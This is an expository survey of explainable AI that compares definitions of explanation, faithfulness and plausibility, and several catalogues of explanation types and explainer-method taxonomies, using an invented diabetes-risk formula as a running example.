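# Types of explanation for AI systems: reasoning traces, provenance, justifications, intuitions, contrastive explanations and their combination

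## What it means to explain an AI system

An explanation of an AI system helps a person understand what the system did, how it works, or why its output deserves acceptance. Programs have offered explanations since the 1970s, when medical expert systems (programs that reason from rules written by human experts) could answer a physician who asked why. The research field is now called explainable AI, or XAI, and it has grown as AI has come to be used in decisions about loans, diagnoses and jail sentences. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites the American Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the European Union's data protection regulation as rules that call for information about the reasoning behind a decision.

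People want explanations for different reasons. A developer wants to find a bug, a user wants to decide how far to rely on an answer, and a company has to satisfy a regulator. Terminology also varies. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, where some writers speak of explainability and others of interpretability or transparency, with no agreement on how the three relate.

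One invented example will do for every type of explanation. A clinic uses a small model to score each patient's risk of diabetes from three measurements: blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre, body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and age in years. The formula is

score = 0.04 × (glucose − 100) + 0.08 × (BMI − 25) + 0.03 × (age − 40)

and the model flags any patient who scores 2.0 or more. Two patients come in.

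| Patient | Glucose | BMI | Age | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 33 | 50 | 1.60 + 0.64 + 0.30 = 2.54 | yes |
| B | 140 | 25 | 42 | 1.60 + 0.00 + 0.06 = 1.66 | no |

Clinic, patients and formula are all made up, and the formula has no medical authority.

### What there is to explain

The explanandum is what an explanation explains. It may be a single output, such as the flag on patient A, or something more general, such as the role of age in the clinic's scores. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) also distinguishes the explainer, which supplies the information, from the explainee, who receives it. The explainer need not be the system that needs explaining. In the paper's example, Bob tries several times to order coffee from a smart coffee machine and gives up. A notification in his smart-home app later gives the reason: the machine was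 in the middle of a cleaning cycle.

The explanans is the material that explains the explanandum. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) reviews a scheme by Tiddi, d'Aquin and Motta that writes any explanation as a set of four parts, E = {A, P, T, C}. A is the antecedent event, or explanans; P is the posterior event, or explanandum; T is the theory that governs the two; and C is the situation in which they occur. At the clinic, the flag is P, the patient's visit is C, and the formula could serve as T. The choice of A is less obvious, and types of explanation differ largely in what they use for it.

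A local explanation accounts for one output or a small group of them, such as why the model flagged patient A. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all its inputs, such as how it uses age. Phillips and colleagues point out that regression models can supply both. In its simplest form, a regression model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The same weights apply whatever the input values are, so they explain the model as a whole, and applying them to one patient's values explains that patient's output. The clinic's model is a regression model. Few modern models can be explained this way. In a deep neural network, a very large number of weights interact, and an explanation that fits one output well may be quite wrong about the next.

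Regression models and decision trees have an explanation built in, because a person can read the model itself, though this becomes impractical when a formula has thousands of terms. Phillips and colleagues call these models self-interpretable. When nobody can read the model, someone has to produce an explanation afterwards, or post hoc, usually with separate software. This software can often work just by sending inputs to the model and collecting the outputs, without access to its internals. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights then serve as an explanation of how the original model behaves near that input.

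Leue and colleagues use "post hoc" in another sense, for any explanation that comes after the thing it explains. A physician who works through the clinic's formula the day after the flag has a post hoc explanation in this sense, but a built-in one in the machine-learning sense, because it comes straight from the model.

Researchers disagree about whether building explanations into a model makes it less accurate. Phillips and colleagues report the common view that readable models are less accurate, but they also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that often they are not, and that high-stakes decisions should avoid an opaque model unless no readable one can match its accuracy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same checking as any post hoc method. Their example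 is attention, a mechanism in neural networks that gives some parts of the input more weight than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation of the output until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model decides.

### A definition with a reader in it

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process, which is the broadest definition in current use. Under this definition, an explanation can be wrong or unintelligible to everyone who reads it. Separate principles require that the explanation be accurate and that its intended audience understand it.

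*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) defines an explanation as an account of the system, its workings, the implicit and explicit knowledge it reasons with, and the specific decision. The definition also requires the account to be "sensitive to the end-user's understanding, context, and current needs". Understanding is largely a matter of vocabulary and background, so the explanation should use terms the reader knows or define them. Context is the reader's situation. Needs are what the reader has to do next, and an explanation is sufficient when it contains what that task requires.

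Their example is a system that supports an unusual course of treatment. The physician wants to know which aspect of the patient's condition led to the unexpected result, and whether the reasoning agrees with what is known about the biology and the drugs. The patient may first need some basic information about the condition, and then what is special about the case. A hospital administrator or insurance coordinator may want to know about biases that could make the recommendation unfair. Each needs a different explanation of the same output, and none of the three explanations would do for the other two readers. Similarly, the invented clinic's formula fully explains to a statistician how the model works, but may explain nothing to patient A.

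Other definitions also include an audience. ISO/IEC define explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language L, for an audience A and a purpose P, so changing any of the three changes what counts as a good explanation. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, treats explanation as both the process of selecting relevant information and the resulting product, and holds that the recipient's beliefs and background knowledge shape it.

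There is less agreement about how much the reader must gain. Leue and colleagues compare four definitions from software engineering. The most demanding, by Köhl and co-workers, requires the information to make any representative member of the target group understand the explanandum in the relevant respect. Chazette's requires only that the information contribute to understanding. Under the stricter definition, a helpful but partial answer to patient A would not qualify as an explanation. Leue and colleagues side with Chazette because, they argue, explaining usually takes several exchanges.

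They then add a condition that the 2020 definition lacks: the information must be "provably correct", and its contribution to understanding must be measurable. This is reasonable for the software they have in mind, since engineers can derive explanations from verified models of the system. But it would rule out nearly every existing explanation of a large neural network. It seems better to leave correctness out of the definition and judge how correct each explanation is, which the next two terms cover.

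### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the clinic's physician reads in the file that the model flagged patient A because of a family history of diabetes. This explanation is plausible, since diabetes runs in families, but it is unfaithful because the model's formula has no term for family history.

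Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the output is right. If patient A never develops diabetes, the flag was a false alarm, but a correct account of how the formula produced it is still faithful. Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy from explanation accuracy.

An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can do more harm than no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. If it does not, the judge is relying on a false account in a matter with legal consequences. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

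Checking whether users perform better with explanations than without them does not show whether the explanations are faithful, that is, whether they reflect how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions about a text and colours the words that supposedly mattered most. It actually colours random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the coloured words more convincing, so they would trust the correct answers more often and do better at their task, even though the colours have no connection with how the system reached any answer. The case is artificial, but in less extreme cases too, any correlation between convincing explanations and correct outputs will improve users' results, whether or not the explanations are faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language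 Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, the help an explanation gives people towards some goal, as a third quality beside faithfulness and plausibility.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness by intervening on the model or its input. For example, if an explanation identifies certain words as decisive, they delete those words and check whether the output changes. This test is sensible but imperfect, because text with missing words may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

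Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be faithful without exception. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will not match the model. They propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, perhaps with different grades for different tasks or kinds of input. Six years later, Sun still calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem, and reports an experiment on chain of thought, the text that a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. Models trained to do well on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently do better on others, which suggests that the measures capture different things. Anyone can check an explanation of the clinic's formula against the arithmetic, which makes the formula a useful example, but this is little reason to expect other systems to be like it.

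### Where the five types come from

Chari and colleagues wrote two companion chapters. *Foundations* surveys the history of explanation in four kinds of system, and *Directions* opens by summarizing what each kind contributed. Expert systems and semantic-web applications (programs that work with web data whose meaning is machine-readable) mainly provided reasoning traces, provenance and justifications. Cognitive assistants, which help people with everyday or office tasks, could adapt the form of an explanation to the user. Machine learning provided an intuition of how a model works, which Chari and colleagues also credit to expert systems.

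That summary contains four types and one manner of delivery. Adapting to the user is something a system can do with any type of explanation, and it reappears as the condition in the 2020 definition. The fifth type, the contrastive explanation, comes from elsewhere in the chapters: *Foundations* credits deep learning with the means to offer contrasts, and *Directions* defines the type. The grouping of five thus comes from reading the chapters together. Each type has its own characteristic question, here about the clinic:

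- A reasoning trace is a record of the steps a system took, or presents itself as having taken, to reach a result. "What steps led from patient A's measurements to the flag?"
- Provenance is an account of where data, knowledge, a model or a statement came from and who or what produced it. "Which laboratory measured the glucose, and who chose 2.0 as the threshold?"
- A justification gives reasons why a result is correct or acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it. "What medical grounds are there for treating patient A as being at risk?"
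- An intuition is a rough working idea, in the reader's mind, of how a model behaves. "What sort of patient does this model tend to flag?"
- A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" "Why did the model flag patient A and not patient B?"

Chari and colleagues observe that the capabilities of AI systems, more than the demands of users, have driven which explanations are offered. Expert systems offered traces, for example, because a rule-based program can produce a trace of its rules with little extra work. Because these five types arose in this way, the list need not be complete and the types can overlap. In *Foundations*, Chari and colleagues describe contrastive explanations as one way to give an intuition of how a model functions. Their catalogue in *Directions* lists nine types, and of the five, only traces and contrastive explanations appear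 in it by name.

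## Catalogues based on users' questions and on content

The five types are one of several ways to classify explanations. Some researchers classify them by the question a user asks, and others by the information the answer contains. These catalogues share much of their vocabulary, but the same word often has different meanings across them, and "why" has at least three.

### Expert systems

Developers of expert systems mostly tried to answer the questions why, how and what. According to an overview by Dhaliwal and co-workers, as reported by Chari and colleagues, a why explanation gives the justification for a conclusion, a how explanation contains a trace of the system's operation, and a what explanation lists the decision variables. For patient A at the invented clinic, the how explanation would be the sum 1.60 + 0.64 + 0.30 = 2.54, and the what explanation would be glucose, BMI and age. The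 why explanation would have to connect these measurements with diabetes, and the formula contains no information about that connection.

The words "why" and "how" had other meanings in MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) reports that a physician typed WHY to ask why the system was requesting a piece of information, and HOW to ask how it had reached an answer. Both commands printed parts of the reasoning trace, so WHY in MYCIN gave no justification in Dhaliwal's sense.

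Southwick also describes Joe, a program that Wick and Slagle presented in 1989. They took the questions for Joe from news reporting: who, what, where, when, why and how. Joe used the ordinary trace to answer "what", "how" and "why". It recorded who made each data entry to answer "who", and the time of each value to answer "when". These last two are questions of provenance, which in 2020 Chari and colleagues still described as a neglected part of explanation.

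Other researchers started from the knowledge a system needs in order to explain itself. Chandrasekaran, Tanner and Josephson (1989), in *Explaining control strategies in problem solving*, set aside presentation, dialogue and the modelling of users, and concentrated on how a system understands its own knowledge and strategies. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, cites them for three ideas behind nearly all research on expert-system explanation: a trace can explain what a program did, deeper knowledge can justify its rules, and an explanation can describe its strategy. Southwick makes the same division and illustrates it with a program that blames a clogged fuel filter for a dead engine:

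- The reasoning trace reports that the user mentioned spluttering, and that a rule links this symptom to the filter.
- The strategic explanation reports that the program had three engine subsystems to check and began with the fuel system because the symptoms pointed there.
- The deep explanation states that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails.

Southwick then illustrates the division with symbols. Suppose a program has the fact P and the rules P → R and R → S, from which it concludes S. The trace is "S because P, P → R and R → S". The strategic explanation might be that the program used P → R because it selects rules from left to right. The deep explanation gives grounds for a rule, for example that P → R holds because P → P′ and P′ → R, which may have to come from another database. The trace needs only what is already in the rule base. A strategic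 explanation needs a record of how the program orders its work, and a deep explanation needs a causal model of the subject.

Wick also borrows a distinction from Chandrasekaran and colleagues between decision explanations, which describe the steps behind a solution, and world explanations, which describe things such as how the heart works. Traces and strategies are decision explanations. A deep explanation is largely about the world, so it can justify a conclusion without showing how the program reached it. The explanation about the fuel filter, for example, would be true even if no program had used it. Wick added reconstruction to the three ideas, in which a separate process builds the explanation after the problem has been solved. Reconstruction is a way of producing explanations, which could be of any type.

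*Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviewed the research on how people use explanations. Its classification by content kept traces, justifications and strategic explanations, and added terminological explanations, which define the terms a system uses. Gregor and Benbasat found that explanations matter to users who notice an anomaly, want to learn, or need a specific piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. For patient A, a definition of BMI would be such a piece of knowledge, and only a terminological explanation supplies it.

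*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) sorts explanations by focus, the part of the system's work being explained. An explanation of the evidence identifies the hypothesis that accounts for the findings, such as the disease behind a set of symptoms. An explanation of the model presents the contents of the knowledge base, and an explanation of the reasoning shows how the system reached its results or why it failed to reach others. The review treats several other properties as separate choices. An explanation's purpose may be to describe or to help the user understand, its level may be a single rule or a whole chain, and its content may be causal or not. Three foci with two options for each of these three properties already make 24 combinations, and a flat list of types can name only a few of them.

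### Lists of users' questions

In 2009 and 2010, Lim and Dey listed everyday questions that people might ask context-aware applications, which are programs that respond to sensor readings about the user's situation. Some questions are about the system's state and others are about how it infers its results. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) extended the definitions to machine learning in general. The table applies them to patient A.

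| Question | What the answer contains | Answer for patient A |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The current input values | Glucose 140, BMI 33, age 50 |
| What Output | The current result and the other possible results | A flag; the only alternative is no flag |
| Certainty | How sure the system is of the result | Not available, since 2.54 is a score and not a probability |
| Why | The rules or input features behind the result | Glucose supplied 1.60 of the score, BMI 0.64 and age 0.30 |
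| Why Not | Why a particular alternative did not occur | Without the 0.64 from BMI, the score would be 1.90, below the threshold |
| How To | A change that would lead to a different result | Glucose below 126.5, with BMI and age unchanged |
| What If | The result for values that the user chooses | With glucose at 120, the score would be 1.74 and there would be no flag |
| When | A case or circumstance in which a given result occurs | A patient with glucose 150, BMI 30 and age 60 scores 3.00 and gets a flag |

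"Why" has its third meaning here. It asks what in the inputs or rules led to the output, which would be closer to a how explanation in Dhaliwal's scheme. Lim originally used "When" for the time of the system's inference, but the 2019 paper redefines it to cover examples and typical cases.

Certainty covers three quantities in the 2019 version. The prior probability is how common an outcome is in general. The conditional probability is how common it is among cases that share some features, such as the risk of a disease among all men. The posterior probability is how likely the outcome is in the case at hand, given all the information the system has about it. A physician who hears that a result is "90 per cent certain" could mistake one of these for another.

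*Why these Explanations?* also links the questions to people's reasons for asking them and to the explainer methods that can answer them, using a framework that Wang, Lim and two co-authors published the same year. Starting from the user's purpose is sensible, because learners' goals determined what counted as a good explanation in experiments by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues cite these experiments in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA. Lim and colleagues work through three goals.

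The first goal is to find the causes of a result. A user can look through the inputs for a surprising value, but a list of inputs doesn't show which one matters. A Why explanation narrows the search with a rule trace or with feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. A Why Not explanation narrows it further to the features that separate the actual result from the expected one. Users who suspect a cause that is not among the inputs can try TCAV, which tests whether a concept they choose, such as stripes in pictures of zebras, influences the model.

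People who want to learn how a system generally behaves can use Certainty and When explanations. Certainty explanations help them reason from many cases, and When explanations give them single cases to reason from by analogy. Suitable cases include a prototype, which is typical of its outcome; an example close to the boundary between two outcomes; and a case much like the present one but with a different outcome. Patient B, who has the same glucose as patient A but no flag, would be a fairly good example of the last kind.

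To predict or control a system, a user can read its full set of rules, ask a How To question, or try out values with What If questions. Lim and colleagues know of no feature attribution explanation that serves this goal, and call this "a big gap" in research, given how popular attribution is. The clinic example supports them, because the attribution shows Patient A that glucose contributed 1.60 to the score, but not how far glucose would have to fall to change the result. Calculating that requires the weight of 0.04 per milligram per decilitre, and a deep neural network has no such constant weight.

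They recommend Anchors, a method by Ribeiro and co-workers, for How To questions, but this match is weaker. An anchor is a set of conditions sufficient for a prediction. For example, the words "not bad" may be enough for a computer to class a film review as favourable. Someone who asks a How To question generally wants to change the result, but an anchor shows what would keep it the same.

Later research by Lim and Dey also gives reason to doubt a fixed match between questions and goals. Users of a mobile application who wanted to know how it would behave in a new situation could ask What If, or act out the situation and then ask Why. *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR* (2021) reproduces a longer list by Lim, with entries for situation, visualization and control. It also reports Lim's finding that some users wanted to know what the normal process had been before an anomaly. A model's inputs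 and outputs may contain no record of the normal process.

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) presents a larger question bank. Liao and colleagues wrote typical user questions that existing explainer methods could address, showed them to 20 designers and user-experience practitioners who worked on AI products, and used the interviews to extend the bank. Its main categories are input, output, performance, how, why, why not, what if, how to be that, and how to still be this. The last two separate what would change a prediction from what could vary without changing it, which Lim and colleagues combine in their use of Anchors.

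In this bank, "input" means the data that trained the model, whereas Lim and Dey use the word for the values in the current case. The input questions include where the data came from and how people produced the labels. The performance questions cover how often the system makes mistakes and in which situations. These may matter more to the clinic's physician than the arithmetic behind one score, because a model can apply its formula correctly to every patient and still be wrong about many of them.

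### Catalogues drawn from the literature

Lists of questions are based on what users might want to know, whereas Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, collected explanations that systems had given their users. They searched four databases in August 2016, found 1,209 papers and kept 217, on expert systems, recommender systems and other software that gives advice. They drew their categories from these papers. *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR* reports that Nunes and Jannach identified 17 kinds of explanation content.

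Nunes and Jannach built their catalogue only from explanations for end users about a specific decision among a limited number of alternatives. They excluded visualizations for data scientists and background knowledge that does not depend on the decision. A general account of how the clinic's model treats age would therefore not qualify, although it could help a physician interpret many scores.

Chari and colleagues compiled their nine types from a literature review for a project on explainable health assistants. Computer science already had good descriptions of contrastive, counterfactual, case-based and trace-based explanations. The researchers turned to other fields, such as philosophy, for statistical, everyday and scientific explanations. Each type comes with a question that a healthcare provider might ask, reworded here.

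| Type | Definition | Question from a healthcare provider |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based | Supports a conclusion with earlier cases, often by their similarity to the present one | Where else has the system made this recommendation? |
| Contextual | Refers to the user, situation or wider environment, beyond the explicit inputs and output | What about the current situation led to this suggestion now? |
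| Contrastive | Compares the given output with an alternative that did not occur | Why give this new drug and not the one I usually prescribe? |
| Counterfactual | States what result different inputs would have produced | Would the treatment plan be the same if the patient had a high cardiovascular risk? |
| Everyday | Appeals to the user's general knowledge of how the world works | Why should staff wear gloves with high-risk patients? |
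| Scientific | Refers to the results of rigorous methods, including theories, models and measurements | What is the biological basis for the recommendation? |
| Simulation-based | Uses an imagined or working imitation of a system or process and its results | What would happen if we followed the recommendation? |
| Statistical | Gives numerical evidence of how often an outcome occurs under stated conditions | What share of similar patients recovered with this treatment? |
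| Trace-based | Describes the sequence of steps by which the system reached its result | What steps led the system to this recommendation? |

The types in this list are defined by different criteria. Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are defined by the form of question each answers; scientific, statistical and everyday explanations, by the knowledge they draw on; and simulation-based explanations, by how someone obtains them. One explanation can therefore fit several definitions. Chari and colleagues acknowledge this for simulations, which can have statistical and trace-based elements because people can run them many times and observe what happens inside.

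They also set aside how hard each type would be to build. An everyday explanation requires common-sense knowledge, which they expected to be difficult to gather and use. Large language models can now easily produce fluent everyday explanations, but fluency only makes them more plausible.

Emamirad, Omran and colleagues (2023), in *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, still found that most types of explanation in the literature answer only "how" and "why". They classify explanations differently from the expert-system researchers. They describe contrastive and counterfactual explanations as ways to provide a justification or an argument, and relate causal explanations to traces. Southwick had classed causal accounts as deep explanations because a trace does not contain them. The disagreement depends on whether "causes" means the events inside the program or the mechanism in the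 engine or the patient.

### Explanations owed to the people affected

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. The guidance is for organisations that have to explain decisions to the people affected, and it sorts explanations by what those people may need to know. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

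It has six types. Tetherless World's *Explanation Types*, an online catalogue, adds them to the nine above and credits a paper by Zhou and co-workers. At the clinic, they would work as follows:

- Rationale gives the reasons that led to the flag, in a form patient A can follow and dispute.
- Responsibility identifies who developed and runs the model, and whom patient A can ask for a human review.
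- Data covers what information the clinic used for this decision and for training and testing the model.
- Fairness covers the steps taken against bias, and whether patient A received equitable treatment.
- Safety and performance covers the steps taken to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- Impact describes what the flag could mean for patient A and for society.

Only the rationale explanation is mainly about how the system reached its output. Much of the rest concerns the organisation's conduct, which Lim and Dey's questions do not cover. *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR* gives the example of credit companies, which buy hundreds of thousands of profiles of unidentified applicants but do not directly take them into account in their explanations. A data explanation could tell a rejected applicant that these profiles exist.

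Explanations about conduct are limited because good conduct does not guarantee a good result. The clinic could truthfully describe every precaution it took against bias and still have a model that works badly for some group of patients. A fairness explanation is more convincing when it also includes measured error rates for different groups.

### Language models and agents

Most of these catalogues suit a model that chooses among a few outcomes. For the clinic, a complete What Output explanation lists the possible outcomes in one line. A language model that writes a page of text has no such list, and a reader who asks why it wrote this page and not another first has to pick out the sentence or claim in question. "Inputs" is also less definite, because a language model's output depends on the user's request, any documents supplied, and its training data. This makes it essential to distinguish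 Liao's training data from Lim and Dey's current values.

An agent carries out a task over many steps, so it needs to explain its plan as well as its result. Researchers in automated planning had listed what such explanations should cover before language-model agents became common. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, reports five things that a planning system must explain: why it chose an action, why it did not choose another, why its decisions are the best available, why it cannot carry out certain actions, and why the original plan does or does not need to change.

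The agent must also remember the episode. It should keep the states, actions and values it considered while planning, a trace of what happened when it carried out the plan, and any anomalies that made it revise the plan. Without this record, an agent that has abandoned its original plan could explain its final actions but leave the user unaware that anything went wrong.

### How the catalogues match the five types

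The table lists the entries of each catalogue beside their nearest equivalents among the five types. Many matches are approximate, and a dash means there is no match.

| Catalogue | Reasoning trace | Provenance | Justification | Intuition | Contrastive explanation | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-system questions | How | – | Why | – | – | What |
| Three-way division | Trace | – | Deep | – | – | Strategic |
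| Gregor and Benbasat | Trace | – | Justification | – | – | Strategic, terminological |
| Lim and Dey, as revised in 2019 | Why, as a rule trace | – | – | When | Why Not, How To, What If | Inputs, What Output, Certainty |
| Liao, Gruen and Miller | Why, in part | Input | – | How | Why not, what if, how to be that, how to still be this | Output, performance |
| Chari and colleagues | Trace-based | – | Scientific, statistical, case-based, everyday | – | Contrastive, counterfactual | Contextual, simulation-based |
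| UK guidance | Rationale | Data, responsibility in part | Fairness, safety and performance | – | – | Impact |

Strategic explanations are hard to classify because they report something the program did, as a trace does, but in terms general enough to give the reader a rough idea of how the program works. What If and counterfactual answers are grouped under contrastive explanations because they supply the material for a contrast. If patient A is told only that a glucose of 120 would not have been flagged, the patient still has to work out why 140 was.

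Most of the rows leave out provenance. The clearest exceptions are Joe's "who" and "when", Liao's questions about training data, and the guidance's "data" type. This may be because people recorded the origin of the data, if at all, outside the program that did the reasoning, so an explanation assembled from that program could not include it.

Intuition has few equivalents for a different reason. The catalogues sort what a system can supply, but readers form intuitions themselves, and almost any entry in the table could contribute to one. A physician who has seen a few hundred Why explanations will probably have a fair idea of which patients the model flags, even if nobody explained the model as a whole.

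## Catalogues based on technique, and the problem of overlapping types

Lists based on users' questions or on content classify explanations, whereas machine-learning researchers more often classify explainer methods, the algorithms that produce explanations. Methods and kinds of explanation do not correspond one to one. Applied to the clinic's model, for example, LIME would assign a weight to each of glucose, BMI and age. A physician could use these weights in three kinds of explanation: to show why the model flagged patient A, to form a general idea of how it treats BMI, or to work out why it treated patients A and B differently.

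### Four ways to sort explainer methods

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose or discuss such taxonomies. The papers broadly share three distinctions. They separate built-in from post hoc explanations, local from global explanations, and post hoc methods that work on any model (model-agnostic) from those that work only on a particular kind, such as neural networks (model-specific). Beyond these distinctions, Speith found four approaches among the papers.

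The functioning-based approach sorts methods by how they extract information from a model. Samek and Müller, for example, put methods that alter the input slightly and observe the output in one category, and methods that use the model's internal structure, such as its gradients, in another. Gradients measure how steeply the output changes with each input. Samek and Müller also have a category for methods that combine other methods' explanations. The result-based approach, which McDermid and co-workers follow, sorts methods by whether they produce feature importance scores, examples, or a surrogate model (a simpler model that approximates the original).

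The conceptual approach describes each method along several dimensions at once. The three shared distinctions are the core dimensions, and researchers can add others. Vilone and Longo add the output format, and Sokol and Flach list more than 30 dimensions. The mixed approach, used by Angelov and co-workers and by Belle and Papantonis, first separates built-in from post hoc methods and model-agnostic from model-specific ones. Its lowest level has four categories: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

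LIME appears in five of the taxonomies that Speith compares method by method:

| Taxonomy | Approach | Category for LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Samek and Müller | Functioning | Explaining with surrogates |
| McDermid and co-workers | Result | Feature importance, perturbation-based |
| Vilone and Longo | Conceptual | Mixed output format |
| Belle and Papantonis | Mixed | Explanation by simplification |
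| Angelov and co-workers | Mixed | Surrogate model |

Some of this disagreement is only verbal, since "simplification" here means building a surrogate. Some of it arises because LIME perturbs the input, builds a surrogate and scores the features, so several descriptions of it are true. Speith thinks LIME could plausibly go into all four of the lowest categories in the mixed approach, although diagrams of that approach present them as alternatives.

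Other disagreements are about how to classify a method, and better vocabulary would not settle them. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, for example, both score the input features of a neural network. McDermid and co-workers class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller instead place DeepLIFT among the methods that use the model's structure and Integrated Gradients among those that perturb the input.

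### Merging the taxonomies

Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a merged taxonomy that adds functioning, result and output format to the conceptual approach as further dimensions. A method can have more than one value on a dimension, so LIME can produce both a surrogate and feature relevance without contradiction. The second is a searchable database in which researchers would classify as many methods as possible, since a taxonomy with a handful of examples is of little practical use. The third is a decision tree, here meaning a flowchart of questions that leads a developer to a suitable method. Speith expects different fields to need different trees, because some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake.

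The merged taxonomy removes most of the contradictions over LIME, but it puts counterfactual explanations under feature relevance, together with ordinary feature attribution. "BMI supplied 0.64 of the score" and "a glucose below 126.5 would have avoided the flag" would belong to the same category, although patient A could learn what would have to change only from the second. Speith suggests subcategories for the kind of feature involved, such as an input variable or a user-defined concept, but these would not separate the two sentences because both concern input variables. Speith also suggests a taxonomy for readers from outside computer science that classifies methods by the type of explanation they produce, which might separate them.

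Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM had already built a decision tree for choosing explanation methods. Their 2019 paper, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, presented it alongside AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit of eight explainer methods and two metrics. The first branch depends on whether the user wants a single fixed explanation or an interactive one. Later branches separate explanations of the data from explanations of the model, local from global explanations, and built-in from post hoc ones. The last step is to choose the form of the explanation, such as features, sample cases or a surrogate model.

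Arya and colleagues illustrate the tree with three people at a bank. A loan officer wants to check the model's approval of an applicant named Alice, and arrives at a method that finds similar applicants. Bob, whose application failed, wants to know what he could change, and arrives at a method that identifies the decisive features of his profile. A bank executive wants to know whether the model is reasonable overall, and arrives at a surrogate for the whole model. The example makes the tree resemble a list of users' questions, though Arya and colleagues expect that a data scientist will usually choose the method.

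The tree separates methods less finely than the example suggests. LIME, SHAP, image-highlighting methods and counterfactual explanations all end on the same branch, so a user who reaches it still has to choose between a score and a statement of what to change. A method can also belong in two places, depending on how someone uses it. The toolkit includes an algorithm that learns short, readable rules from data, which makes it a built-in explanation. If the executive instead trained it on the original model's predictions, it would be a surrogate. Arya and colleagues do not claim that the taxonomy is complete.

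In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) tried to build a complete taxonomy by reviewing more than 50 surveys and merging their terms. They illustrated it with more than 50 methods. They found that most earlier taxonomies were shallow, limited to a subfield, or little more than a chapter plan for the survey that contained them. Even the detailed surveys each lacked aspects that others covered.

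Schwalbe and Finzel classify methods by aspect, a property such as whether a method needs access to the model's internals. This helps engineers, who can turn an aspect into a requirement, for example that the method must be model-agnostic or must give the reader only a little information. Schwalbe and Finzel leave the analysis of the reader's background and purpose to other work. A clinic can therefore use their taxonomy to find methods that satisfy a requirement, but it has to find out for itself what patient A needs.

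Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, blame the clutter in taxonomies on the lack of formal definitions. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the processes that connect them, to define an explanation as either a set of sentences in some formal language or an interpretation that makes those sentences true. One of their examples is the rule that anything that flies and is not an animal is a plane. The definition is precise but very broad, since the sentences may state anything about the system and its inputs or outputs. It covers both traces and feature attributions without distinguishing between them.

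### Whether the five types are a classification

A strict classification divides things by one criterion at a time and puts each thing in one category. Each of the five types is defined by a different criterion. A reasoning trace is a record, provenance is an origin, a justification is a set of reasons, an intuition is an effect on the reader, and a contrastive explanation is defined by the form of the question it answers. A single text can meet several of these criteria.

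Suppose the clinic's physician reads, "Patient A's BMI added 0.64, which took the score past 2.0, while patient B's BMI added nothing." This sentence is part of a trace because it gives a step in the calculation. It is also contrastive because it explains why the model flagged one patient and not the other. If the physician comes away thinking that BMI often decides whether patients with a glucose of 140 are flagged, it has produced an intuition as well. All three types overlap in this one sentence, whereas a long explanation with a paragraph for each type would only place them side by side.

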